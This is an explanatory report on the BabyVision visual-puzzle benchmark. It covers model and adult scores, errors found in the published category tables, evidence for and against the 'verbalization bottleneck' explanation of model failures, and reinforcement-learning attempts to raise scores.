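Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in Chen and colleagues' January tests, answered about half of the 388 questions correctly. No other model got much more than a third right. The table separates closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, from open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

| Who took the test | Developer | Type | Score |
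|---|---|---|---|
| 16 adults | | | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | closed | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | closed | 34.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | closed | 30.2% |
| Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | open | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Alibaba | closed | 19.2% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | open | 19.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | Zhipu AI | open | 17.6% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | closed | 16.2% |
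| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | Xiaomi | open | 15.1% |
| Step3 | StepFun | open | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | 14.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Moonshot AI | open | 12.4% |

Newer models have beaten all of these scores. In November 2026, for example, *ResVision* listed a score of 55.1% for Kimi K3 without tools or special image resizing.

The top three models were all closed, and each beat the best open model by at least eight points. That open model, from Alibaba, outscored the other three closed models, including Alibaba's own. The persistent gap that Chen and colleagues describe between closed and open models therefore holds only at the top of the table. The models at the bottom scored close to what guessing would produce, so their order means little.

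### Errors in the published category scores

Chen and colleagues also published scores for the four categories and the 22 subtypes. Readers can check a category score by averaging its subtype scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subtype.

Gemini scored 61.4% on the 35 Count Same Patterns questions, for example, which is 21.5 correct answers. With the other seven subtypes of fine-grained discrimination, the total is

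21.5 + 12.5 + 10.5 + 10 + 12 + 2.5 + 9 + 9.5 = 87.5 correct answers out of 163, or 53.7%.

The published score for the category is 46.2%. For spatial perception, the same calculation gives

18 + 4.5 + 8.5 + 5 + 6 = 42 correct answers out of 91, or 46.2%,

and the published score is 53.7%. Chen and colleagues appear to have swapped the two.

| Category | Gemini's correct answers | Questions | Recalculated score | Published score |
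|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 87.5 | 163 | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Visual tracking | 36 | 83 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Spatial perception | 42 | 91 | 46.2% | 53.7% |
| Visual pattern recognition | 27.5 | 51 | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Full test | 193 | 388 | 49.7% | 49.7% |

The overall score supports this explanation. The average of the four published category scores, weighted by number of questions, is 48.4%, but after the swap it is 49.7%, which matches the published overall score. Doubao has the same problem with a different pair of categories. Its subtype scores give 37.7% for fine-grained discrimination and 39.2% for visual pattern recognition, but the published table reverses them. Doubao's overall score is also correct.

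The half-answers throughout Gemini's column again suggest two runs rather than three. GPT-5.2, Doubao and Qwen3-VL-Plus also have half-answers. The columns for Claude, Grok-4 and the open models contain thirds of an answer, which is consistent with three runs.

Gemini's published standard deviations are also consistent with two runs if the figures for the two swapped categories are switched too. With two runs, the standard deviation is half the difference between the scores. An average of 87.5 correct answers requires two whole-number scores that differ by an odd number. The standard deviation printed for fine-grained discrimination, 5.5 points, would mean a difference of 18 answers, which doesn't fit because 18 is even. The one printed for spatial perception, 1.5 points, would mean a difference of five answers, which fits scores of 85 and 90.

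The same method gives 34 and 38 correct answers for visual tracking, 37 and 47 for spatial perception, and 27 and 28 for visual pattern recognition. The overall standard deviation of 2.6 points is only possible if one run was better in all four categories, so Gemini got 183 questions right in one run and 203 in the other. Half of that difference came from spatial perception.

All these figures are calculated from Chen and colleagues' numbers. There is no sign of a published correction. The conference abstract of *BabyVision* repeats the overall scores for Gemini and the adults, and the front page of the project's repository repeats those for the closed models. Neither mentions a change to the category scores. The January results file in the repository should show how many runs each model had.

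The swap hardly matters for Doubao, whose two scores differ by 1.5 points, but it does matter for Gemini. Gemini did about as well in fine-grained discrimination as in pattern recognition, though the published table makes fine-grained discrimination look like one of its weaker categories. Gemini got about 60 more questions right than GPT-5.2, and 43 of those were in fine-grained discrimination, ten in spatial perception and seven in visual tracking. In pattern recognition, GPT-5.2 was ahead by half a question.

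### Scores on individual kinds of puzzle

No model matched the adults on any of the 22 subtypes. The gaps varied widely, though, and the models did not all find the same puzzles hard. These are the scores of the adults and five closed models on eight subtypes, in per cent:

| Subtype (questions) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Doubao 1.8 | Grok-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
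| Count 3D Blocks (22) | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Find the Same (17) | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 26.5 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| Find the Different (16) | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines Observation (9) | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect the Lines (19) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 2.6 | 29.8 | 8.8 |
| Maze (20) | 95 | 30 | 15 | 17.5 | 21.7 | 8.3 |
| Logic Patterns (14) | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
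| Rotation Patterns (10) | 100 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 33.3 | 36.7 |

Counting stacked blocks, including those hidden behind or beneath the visible ones, was hard for every model. Chen and colleagues give Gemini's 20.5% as the best score, but their table of Qwen models lists 21.2% for the 235B model without thinking.

Gemini got 66.7% on Count Clusters and 61.4% on Count Same Patterns, so it could often count things in a flat picture. It also got 66.7% on 3D Views, where the solver works out how a solid looks from another side. Its trouble seems to have come from combining the two skills to count partly hidden parts of a solid. This is only suggestive, because nobody matched the difficulty of the drawings across subtypes. Claude had trouble even with flat pictures, getting 6.7% on Count Same Patterns.

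In Find the Same, test-takers look for identical figures among similar ones. Doubao scored highest among the models, with 26.5%, and Gemini scored only 14.7%. The puzzles were fairly hard for adults too. Their 80% was their second-lowest score, after 77.8% on unfolding cubes, but it was still more than 50 points above Doubao's.

On Find the Different, Gemini did much better, averaging nine of the 16 questions right. Claude and Grok-4 got no answers right in three runs, or 48 attempts each. EvalScope's page on *BabyVision* lists the puzzle with 49 tigers under this subtype. Guessing helps very little on a puzzle like that, so the two models' zero scores are clearer evidence of failure than a low score on multiple choice would be.

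The results on Lines Observation were the most uneven. Gemini got seven questions right in one run and eight in the other, and GPT-5.2 got five. Doubao averaged one, and the largest Qwen model averaged less than one. The other eight models in the main tables scored zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models cannot trace curves through crossings at all.

Scores on Connect the Lines, where models also have to stay on the right line at crossings, make that conclusion doubtful. Gemini fell from 83.3% to 13.2%, while Grok-4 rose from zero to 29.8%. If a single tracing skill decided both results, the two models should have kept the same order. Lucky guesses might explain some of Grok-4's correct answers, but not Gemini's low score. The form of the answer or the number of lines may matter as much as the crossings. Lines Observation also has only nine questions, too few for a general conclusion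 about tracing.

Maze scores had little relation to overall scores. Kimi-VL, which came last on the full test, got 23.3% of the mazes right, more than GPT-5.2 or Doubao. Five of the six open models in the main comparison scored between 11% and 24% on mazes, and MiMo-VL scored lower. If a typical maze question has about four possible answers, guessing would score near the top of that range.

The models did best on puzzles with a rule that is easy to state. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both got 67.9% on Logic Patterns, and Doubao got 70% on Rotation Patterns. Chen and colleagues suggest that models can partly reason their way through such puzzles because each change follows a discrete rule. No model in the main tables scored above 50% on Overlay Patterns or Mirroring Patterns.

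Guessing probably raises these scores. In pattern puzzles, the solver picks one of a few drawings, so a blind guess might succeed a quarter to a third of the time. Claude's 36.7% on Rotation Patterns is barely above that. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got 40% on the same puzzles but only 13.1% on the full test. The subtype has ten questions, so Doubao's 70% has a standard error of about 14 points, and its lead over GPT-5.2 and Gemini is not evidence that it was better at rotation.

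### Model size and thinking mode

Chen and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen3VL to see how size and thinking affect the score. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The category columns give the published scores in per cent.

| Model | Fine-grained | Tracking | Spatial | Pattern | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, thinking | 23.3 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 22.2 |
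| 235B, no thinking | 16.4 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 29.4 | 19.5 |
| 32B, thinking | 21.1 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| 8B, thinking | 12.7 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
| 4B, thinking | 12.1 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.6 |

Larger models generally did better, except that the 4B model beat the 8B model by 1.5 points. That difference could easily be chance. The published standard deviations divide by the number of runs, so after three runs the standard error of an average is σ/√2, where σ is the standard deviation. The two models had standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.1 points, which gives the difference between them a standard error of

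√((1.2² + 1.1²)/2) = 1.2 points.

Size helped much more on some kinds of puzzle than on others. On fine-grained discrimination and pattern recognition together, the 4B and 8B models got about 13% right, the 32B model 23% and the 235B model 25%. On tracking and spatial perception together, the scores from smallest to largest were 17%, 13%, 11% and 19%, so the largest model was barely better than one almost 60 times smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that basic visual skills may need new designs or training methods as well as more parameters. The tracking and spatial scores are stronger evidence for this than the 4B model's small lead over the 8B model.

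Two of the tracking scores in the table don't match their subtype scores. For the 235B model without thinking, the published tracking score is 15.3%, but the subtype scores give 14.1%. For the 32B model, the published score is 8.8%, but the subtype scores give 11.2%. Both models' overall scores agree with the published tracking scores, so the mistake is probably in a subtype score. It amounts to one or two questions and changes none of the comparisons here.

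Thinking raised the 235B model's overall score by 2.7 points, or about ten questions. The standard error of this difference is again about 1.2 points, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues say thinking helped consistently, but they report results without thinking for only one model size.

The gain was also concentrated in the fine-grained questions. With thinking, the model got about 11 more of these right, along with one more tracking question but two fewer spatial ones, and its pattern recognition score did not change. Half of the fine-grained gain came from Pattern and Color Completion, where the score rose from 10% to 38.3%. On Count 3D Blocks the score fell from 21.2% to 10.6%, although scores without thinking varied a lot between runs on those puzzles.

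### The adult baseline

The 16 adults' average category scores ranged from 92.3% on fine-grained discrimination to 97.8% on pattern recognition. Chen and colleagues' results table gives no standard deviation for the adults, so it does not show how much scores varied between them.

Some of the adult scores are also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. Chen and colleagues say all 16 adults completed all 388 questions. The published adult score is 100% on nine subtypes, which have 147 questions in total. To score that, the adults would have had to give 2,352 answers without a mistake, including 352 counts of stacked blocks. On the other 241 questions, they were wrong nearly 10% of the time.

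Two further scores are impossible if all sixteen adults answered every question. The published score on the ten Mirroring Patterns questions is 88.9%, but 142 correct answers out of 160 would give 88.8% and 143 would give 89.4%. The published score on the 12 questions about unfolding cubes is 77.8%, but 149 correct answers out of 192 would give 77.6% and 150 would give 78.1%.

One possible explanation is that fewer than 16 adults answered each question, which would make perfect scores easier to achieve and change the fractions. The adult baseline would then be less precise than it looks, and could be too high or too low. This makes little difference to the January comparison. Even if the true adult average were ten points lower, Gemini would still be 34 points behind. It matters more for later models that score close to 94%.

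## The verbalization bottleneck and rival explanations

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures on BabyVision to a single cause, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that current multimodal models translate an image into "language representations" before reasoning about it, and that "visual information that cannot be faithfully expressed in language is lost".

Chen and colleagues distinguish visual properties that are easy to describe, such as "a red car on a road", from those that are hard to describe, such as the precise curve of a boundary or the exact position of a crossing. They say BabyVision targets the second kind, which would explain why models that do well on language-heavy tests do badly on it. They suggest that progress may require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning.

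The BabyVision paper supports the verbalization bottleneck explanation with four wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and with patterns in the scores. It reports no experiment that isolates the cause, such as a comparison of matched puzzles that differ only in how easily their shapes can be described in words. Other researchers have run such tests on different tasks.

### Four wrong answers

Chen and colleagues print an edited version of what Gemini wrote for each puzzle.

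The first puzzle is to choose which of four pieces fills an empty white space in a hexagonal structure. Gemini described the bottom of the space as needing "split legs", then compared the sides of the pieces. It wrote that A had a hexagon sticking out to the right, B had a "shoulder", C had a straight right edge and D had a narrow "neck". On the left, it described B as compact, C as flat and D as having a protrusion. It chose D, but the answer is B. Words like "shoulder" and "compact" fit many outlines, so Gemini could have described two different pieces in the same way. A person would compare each piece's outline directly with the outline of the gap.

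This example fits the hypothesis best, but even here a better description may exist. If the pieces consist of whole hexagons, as Gemini's wording suggests, a list of occupied cells would specify each piece exactly.

In the tangled-lines puzzle, Gemini matched the cup to the green bin and the apple core to the blue one, the reverse of the correct answer. It followed the cup's line left, down the outermost path, along the bottom and up into the green bin. It followed the apple core's line left, down the second vertical line and into the blue bin. It matched the newspaper correctly, but only by giving it the remaining line. Chen and colleagues say Gemini switched lines at crossings, which would explain the swap. But Gemini doesn't mention a crossing in the printed reasoning, so readers can't tell where it left the right line, or whether it misread the picture or lost its place while describing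 the route.

The third puzzle asks how a structure of stacked blocks looks from the right. Gemini went column by column and gave heights of 4, 4, 3 and 2, after checking that nothing taller stood behind the last column. It matched this profile to option C, but the answer is A. Chen and colleagues blame "verbal height logic" that ignores the true structure and what hides what. Yet taking the tallest stack in each column correctly gives a side view, and whole-number heights can be put into words without losing information. Gemini must have misread a height, confused the direction of view or matched a correct profile to the wrong drawing, and a model could make any of these mistakes even with properties that are easy to describe.

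In the octagon puzzle, Gemini wrote that each octagon had eight equal segments, two of them green, two brown and four orange. It decided that the brown pair moved two places anticlockwise at each step and should be at the top next. That led it to option B. It rejected C, the correct option, because brown appeared at the top left and the bottom. If Gemini's account of the segments is right, eight colour names in order describe an octagon completely, and there are only

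8! / (2! × 2! × 4!) = 420 possible arrangements.

Gemini therefore erred in reading the colours or in working out the rule. Chen and colleagues say it concentrated on where the colours were and missed how the structure changed.

Chen and colleagues chose these four examples from about 195 questions that Gemini got wrong in an average run. They call the examples representative but do not report how many of the other errors fit the same explanation. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Gemini could have picked D from a poor visual match and written about necks and shoulders without using that description to choose.

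### Patterns in the scores

The scores give the hypothesis some support. Models tended to do better on puzzles with a rule they could state, such as Logic Patterns, than on puzzles that required comparing shapes closely, such as Find the Same. GPT-5.2 scored 54.9% on visual pattern recognition but only 27.3% on fine-grained discrimination. Chen and colleagues also note that Gemini did fairly well on 3D Views, where geometric rules can help, but poorly on Count 3D Blocks, where the solver has to keep track of hidden volume. Visual tracking, which they consider the hardest category to put into words, was the only category that did not improve when they trained a small model with reinforcement learning.

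Other results suggest that how easily a property can be put into words predicts the scores only loosely. With the swapped category scores corrected, Gemini did about equally well on fine-grained discrimination and pattern recognition, so at the category level it shows no advantage on rules that can be stated in words. Its best subtype was Lines Observation, which requires following curves through crossings, a task that is hard to do in words. Its third-worst was counting blocks, although a solver can write down the height of each stack as a number.

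### Three places where detail could disappear

The language model receives visual tokens rather than a caption, and those tokens normally remain available while it writes its reasoning and answer. "Translating into language" could therefore mean several things. Detail could be lost in three places, and each possibility leads to different predictions.

| Where the detail disappears | What to expect if this is the main problem |
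|---|---|
| In the vision encoder | Other software cannot recover the detail from the encoder's output. Enlarging the image helps, but longer reasoning does not. |
| In the language model, which receives the detail but does not use it | Other software can recover the detail when the model answers wrongly. Training the language model helps even if the encoder stays the same. |
| In the written reasoning | The model does better when it answers immediately, or when it reasons in images or visual tokens. |

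*Skip the Talk, Re-Focus on Vision* (2026), a study of models that mark regions of an image, expresses the loss in written reasoning mathematically. Let Z be the model's internal state, T the text it writes from that state, and M the result it has to predict. Then

I(M; T) ≤ I(M; Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The two sides are equal only if the text keeps everything in Z that helps to predict M.

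This holds even if the text does not describe the whole picture. "The cup's line ends at the blue bin" leaves out the curve but includes everything needed to answer the question. The difficulty of describing a curve exactly therefore does not, by itself, explain a wrong answer.

The inequality also compares the internal state with the text alone. In an ordinary multimodal model, the visual tokens V are still there when the model answers, and

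I(M; T, V) ≥ I(M; V).

Adding text cannot reduce the information available, but it can mislead the model or draw its attention away from the image. So the theory is not enough to determine how much written reasoning hurts performance.

### Loss in the encoder

The clearest evidence about image detail on BabyVision itself comes from *ResVision*. Its resizing method estimates how fine the patterns are in the busiest parts of an image, then enlarges the image by a factor of

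s = p × f / τ.

Here p is the width in pixels that each visual token covers, f is the fineness of the patterns in cycles per pixel, and τ is the target limit in cycles per token. Upper and lower limits keep the number of tokens reasonable. The models had no tools or extra training in this experiment.

| Model | BabyVision score, ordinary image | BabyVision score, resized image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
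| Qwen 3.8 | 47.2% | 70.9% | 23.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 19.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 14.9 |

Resizing closed between a quarter and a half of each model's gap to the adult average of 94.1%. On MMMU, the college-level exam, it added at most one point. The models wrote out their reasoning at maximum effort with and without resizing, so having to reason in words does not explain why they had failed the puzzles they solved only after resizing.

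Only part of these gains comes from the encoder. Enlarging an image also spreads its objects over more tokens, and in *ResVision*'s counting experiment, the language model failed on crowded tokens even when a simple classifier could read the count from them. Resizing could therefore help both with detail the encoder drops and with detail the language model fails to use.

More visual tokens can also lower scores. With a cropping tool, Kimi K3 averaged 78.7% across BabyVision and four other visual tests at a fixed target of 2,048 visual tokens, but 73.6% at 5,120. *SemVink* (2025) found a related effect with optical illusions that hide content in a larger scene. Models missed the hidden content at full resolution but recognised it in shrunken versions, apparently because the full-size image drew their attention to background detail. If lost fine detail were the only problem, shrinking an image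 should not help.

Studies that classify errors also find many mistakes about what is in the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* assigned a main cause to 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 66% of the failures on images to perception. The most common kinds were misreading orientation, misidentifying something and misjudging size or fit. The cause depended strongly on the task and hardly at all on the model. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), annotators found a perception error in 42 of 44 incorrect reasoning traces.

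Such studies suggest that reasoning failures alone are unlikely to be the general explanation. But a false statement about a picture could come from an encoder that lost the detail or from a language model that failed to use it. Telling these two causes apart requires looking inside the model.

### Detail that arrives but goes unused

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision encoders with complete multimodal models built on them. They used several tasks from BLINK, which a different team created. They kept each encoder frozen when it was joined to a language model, so the visual information was identical in both tests. To test an encoder alone, they mostly compared its vectors directly, for example by picking whichever of four marked points had the vector most similar to the reference point's. For depth, they trained a small additional network.

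These are the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best alone on five of the six tasks:

| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part on two objects of a kind | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Find the different 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
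| Judge which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On most of the tasks, the complete model did no better with the picture than with a blank image. The encoder's vectors contained useful information that the model did not use in its answers.

Fu and colleagues then repeated the visual tests on the vectors inside the adapter and the language model to find where the failure occurred. Most of the information survived, though on some tasks it fell sharply in the last layer. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples helped only slightly. Finally, they trained the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model produced the largest gains.

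Other work is broadly consistent with this. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for separating objects from their surroundings built up through the first two thirds of the language model's layers, then dropped steeply. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model's deeper layers to find the relevant parts of the image, then masked its attention to highlight them. This raised accuracy in four model families without further training, which would be impossible if the models had lost the relevant detail.

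None of these experiments used BabyVision puzzles, and the main models in *Hidden in plain sight* are far older than Gemini 3 Pro. Fu and colleagues also warn that current encoders are not good enough for every task, and that three-dimensional shape is a known weakness. Their results show that a language model can fail to use good visual information, but it is unknown how often this happened in the January tests.

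### Shapes with and without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of the verbalization hypothesis. They gave models a reference shape in one image and asked which of four shapes in a second image matched it. Some shapes had familiar names, such as "star" and "circle", while others were randomly generated squiggles with no name the model could use.

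The team measured accuracy in three ways. In the first, the model answered immediately. In the second, it wrote out its reasoning. In the third, the researchers bypassed the answer and compared the vectors inside the language model, choosing the shape most similar to the reference. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, where guessing would score 25%:

| Shapes | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Internal vectors |
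|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

On the squiggles, the internal vectors were enough to find the right match 86.1% of the time, so most of the necessary detail had reached the language model. Its immediate answers were 29 percentage points less accurate, and accuracy fell another 19 points when it wrote out its reasoning. The 86.1% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the layer that worked best, but that can't explain gaps this large.

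Shahgir and colleagues also examined how the model processed the shapes, using the logit lens, a technique that converts an internal vector into the word it most resembles. In a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, a vector from a picture of a star resembled unrelated words for about the first 30 layers, then words such as "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". A vector from a squiggle resembled "legs". The model seems to have assigned words to the shapes before it wrote anything. This is the best evidence for something like the process that Chen and colleagues describe.

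Names also helped when the researchers made them up. They trained a small Qwen model to call each squiggle by an ordinary noun such as "cup" or "anchor", using tasks unlike the matching test. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0%. When the names were random six-character strings instead, accuracy rose to 62.8%.

The next experiment counts against the idea that models have to work this way. The team trained the same small model directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles and no names. It then scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. Its accuracy at matching maze-like shapes, which were not in the training data, rose from 34.2% to 99.4% for four-by-four grids and from 24.0% to 62.8% for ten-by-ten grids. Its accuracy at matching faces rose by 16 points. Accuracy on the shapes was higher than after the name training, although the logit lens gave less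 distinct words for them.

Shahgir and colleagues conclude that models learn to rely on names as a shortcut during ordinary training, and that the architecture does not require it. *DepthLM* supports this with a different task: stating the distance to a point in a picture, a continuous quantity that people can't judge precisely. Training on text answers, with no change to the architecture, was enough for multimodal models to match specialist vision programs. Both results weaken Chen and colleagues' case for new architectures, though neither shows that training would fix every kind of BabyVision puzzle.

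### Loss in written reasoning

The 19-point drop on squiggles shows that written reasoning can lower scores. When a model has no good name for a shape, it may make up a description and then rely on it. But the drop was unusually large. On the same squiggles, written reasoning lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 8.4 points and the 2-billion-parameter model's by 1.7, while it raised two Gemma models' scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points. When Shahgir and colleagues used points on real objects in photographs, written reasoning helped all the Qwen models, even with parts that had no name. It helped more with named parts. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points on those and 7.6 on unnamed parts.

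BabyVision's own results also suggest that thinking usually helps, though the drop on Count 3D Blocks may be an exception. In the January tests, thinking helped the largest Qwen model most on fine-grained discrimination and not at all on pattern recognition. The hypothesis would predict the opposite, since fine differences should be the hardest to put into words. In *ResVision*, going from low to maximum effort raised Qwen 3.8's score from 69.1% to 77.8%, and Kimi K3 gained even more. Both models had a cropping tool, so some of the extra effort may have gone into looking at the picture again.

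Written reasoning may hurt models' performance by making them neglect the image. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models reconsidered their arguments most often about halfway through their reasoning, but reconsidered what they had seen less and less as they went on. They also did 20% worse on questions that tested the visual steps of their reasoning than on questions about the textual steps. In an example from *VisionPulse* (2026), a model described a car early in its reasoning, then inferred the colour of a traffic light from the car's motion without using the light itself. A traffic light is easy to describe in words, but the model relied on its earlier description when it should have looked again.

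Well-chosen text can also convey a good deal of visual information. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models accurate human-written captions for physics and geometry problems that they had failed because of perception errors. In the best condition, Qwen2.5-VL 32B solved 63.0% of the geometry problems it had failed, so language could express what it had missed in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of its failed problems in one condition, which points to a failure of reasoning. Geometry diagrams are easier to describe than squiggles, so captions might help less on BabyVision.

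*Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) makes a similar point about training. Its method trains a teacher model whose reasoning includes images, then trains a student to reach the same conclusions in text alone. The student keeps visual reasoning abilities that the teacher learned with pictures. This is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck, where reasoning in text would always lose those abilities.

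The main problem probably also varies between models. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. Researchers first give a model better visual information, let it reason for itself, and count how many errors disappear. They then supply better reasoning but keep the model's own visual information. If a stronger reference model also fails a question, the method doesn't count that failure against the tested model's reasoning. The results can differ between two models on the same task. Applied to BabyVision, this method would test the explanation much more directly than four selected answers can.

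### Reasoning in visual tokens or images

If words are the obstacle, a model that can reason visually should do better. Researchers have mainly tried models that produce extra visual tokens as they reason and models that generate whole images. Chen and colleagues favour models that combine image understanding and generation, and name ByteDance's Bagel as an example.

*LanteRn* (2026) describes a model that can pause its text, produce a short series of visual tokens, and then continue writing with those tokens as part of its input. These "latent tokens" are vectors that do not have to correspond to words. *LanteRn* reports matching or beating comparison models on three visual tests, including BLINK.

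Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, examined whether such tokens are responsible for the gains. They studied LanteRn and three similar models, which all learn by combining two objectives:

total loss = text loss + γ × average distance between generated and target tokens.

The text loss penalises wrong words. The target tokens come from a helpful image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the original, and γ sets their weight.

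The team replaced the latent tokens with random noise, zeros or tokens from an unrelated picture, or skipped them. For every model on both main tests, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two points of the original. On a third test, one version of LanteRn scored 83% with its own latent tokens, 82% with noise and 83% with the correct target tokens. Viveiros and colleagues also ran the check on BabyVision and reached very similar conclusions. The models had learned to produce visual tokens but hardly used them.

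The training data seems to be one reason. A crop contains only what is already in the image, so a model has little to gain from using it. When the researchers hid the relevant region of the main image during training, leaving it only in the latent tokens, the model learned to depend on them. It scored 75% with the correct tokens and 59% with noise in their place.

They then trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with target tokens that showed the rotation. The model scored 86% when given the correct tokens but only 33% when it generated its own, and guessing would score 25%. It could use an accurate picture of the rotated shape but could not produce one, so the task remained hard even without the need for words.

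*MentisOculi* (2026) found no consistent advantage for latent tokens on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. The researchers trained two models with latent tokens and compared them with versions trained only on text. The text version did as well or better at all five difficulty levels for one model and at three for the other, even though the latent versions had received more training and had seen correct intermediate pictures.

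Generating whole images has produced more encouraging results. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) argues that people reason both verbally and visually, and that models should gain from doing the same on tasks about the physical world. It also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how much image generation helps.

*Oddin* (2026) compares reasoning in text with generating pictures between steps, using a single model, SenseNova-U1.5. Pictures worked better on four tasks, including a rotation puzzle and joining dots. Text worked better on three: a chain of dominoes, a sliding puzzle and tracking a moving object. The tracking result fits poorly with the verbalization hypothesis, since Chen and colleagues consider tracking the hardest skill to put into words. The comparison may also favour pictures, because the researchers chose only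 tasks on which the model succeeded more than 20% of the time when using pictures.

The Oddin method then trains the model to replace the intermediate pictures with a few latent tokens. This further improved scores on the four tasks where pictures had helped and recovered the losses on the other three. It also beat text on the domino task. The method replaced an average of 7.9 pictures per problem with four blocks of latent tokens and one final picture, which reduced generated tokens by 84%. These are the best results so far for reasoning without words, and they suggest that latent tokens can work when the training pictures show something useful. However, they cover only seven tasks, none from BabyVision.

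A simpler way to keep visual information available is to let an ordinary model look at the image again. *ResVision* tested this on 50 BabyVision pictures by showing Qwen 3.8 an enlarged crop and asking it to place the detail in the full scene. The model was right 72% of the time at every level of enlargement when it also saw the full picture, but only 40% to 58% of the time when it saw the crop alone. The crop made the detail clearer but removed the landmarks that showed where it belonged. Models that can run Python on the image can also measure positions and boundaries and reason about them as numbers, which text can express exactly.

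## First attempts to raise scores: reinforcement learning and drawing the answer

In the January paper, Chen and colleagues tried two ways to raise scores. They trained a small open model on similar puzzles, which raised its score on the full test from 13.1% to 17.9%. They also built BabyVision-Gen, a 280-question version in which a model answers by drawing on the picture instead of putting the solution into words. The best of three image generators got 18.3% of those questions right.

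### How RLVR and GRPO work

The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model tries a question that has a known answer, software checks its final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which later used RLVR on larger models, defines the reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The reasoning itself is not scored, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful answer. Training data takes fairly little work to produce, because nobody has to write out a worked solution.

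Chen and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model tries a maze ten times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.3)/0.46 = 1.53, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.3)/0.46 = −0.65. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct attempts and lowers it for those in the other seven. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 3, so training gives each success more weight when successes are rarer.

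If all ten attempts at a maze are wrong, or all ten are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that maze. Training therefore needs puzzles that the model solves sometimes but not always. A model that solves a puzzle 13.1% of the time will fail all ten attempts about a quarter of the time. At 34.2%, that happens less than 2% of the time.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Chen and colleagues set the upper limit at 0.28, so once a token in a successful attempt has become 28% more likely than when the model generated it, the algorithm stops raising its probability.

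### Training on 1,400 similar puzzles

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model that had scored 13.1% on the full test. They collected 1,400 training puzzles in much the same way as the test questions, but from a wider range of image sources, and removed duplicates. The puzzles covered all four categories. They were easier for the model than the test questions, and it got 34.2% of them right before training.

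The model made ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, and a language model judged whether the final answer matched the key. Training went through the set 18 times, for a total of about 250,000 attempts, and took about three days on eight Nvidia H800 data-centre chips. Accuracy rose steadily on the training puzzles and on similar puzzles that the team had held back.

On BabyVision itself, the trained model got about 18 more questions right per run:

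| Category | Questions | Before | After | Change in correct answers per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 163 | 12.7% | 19.4% | +11.0 |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.0 |
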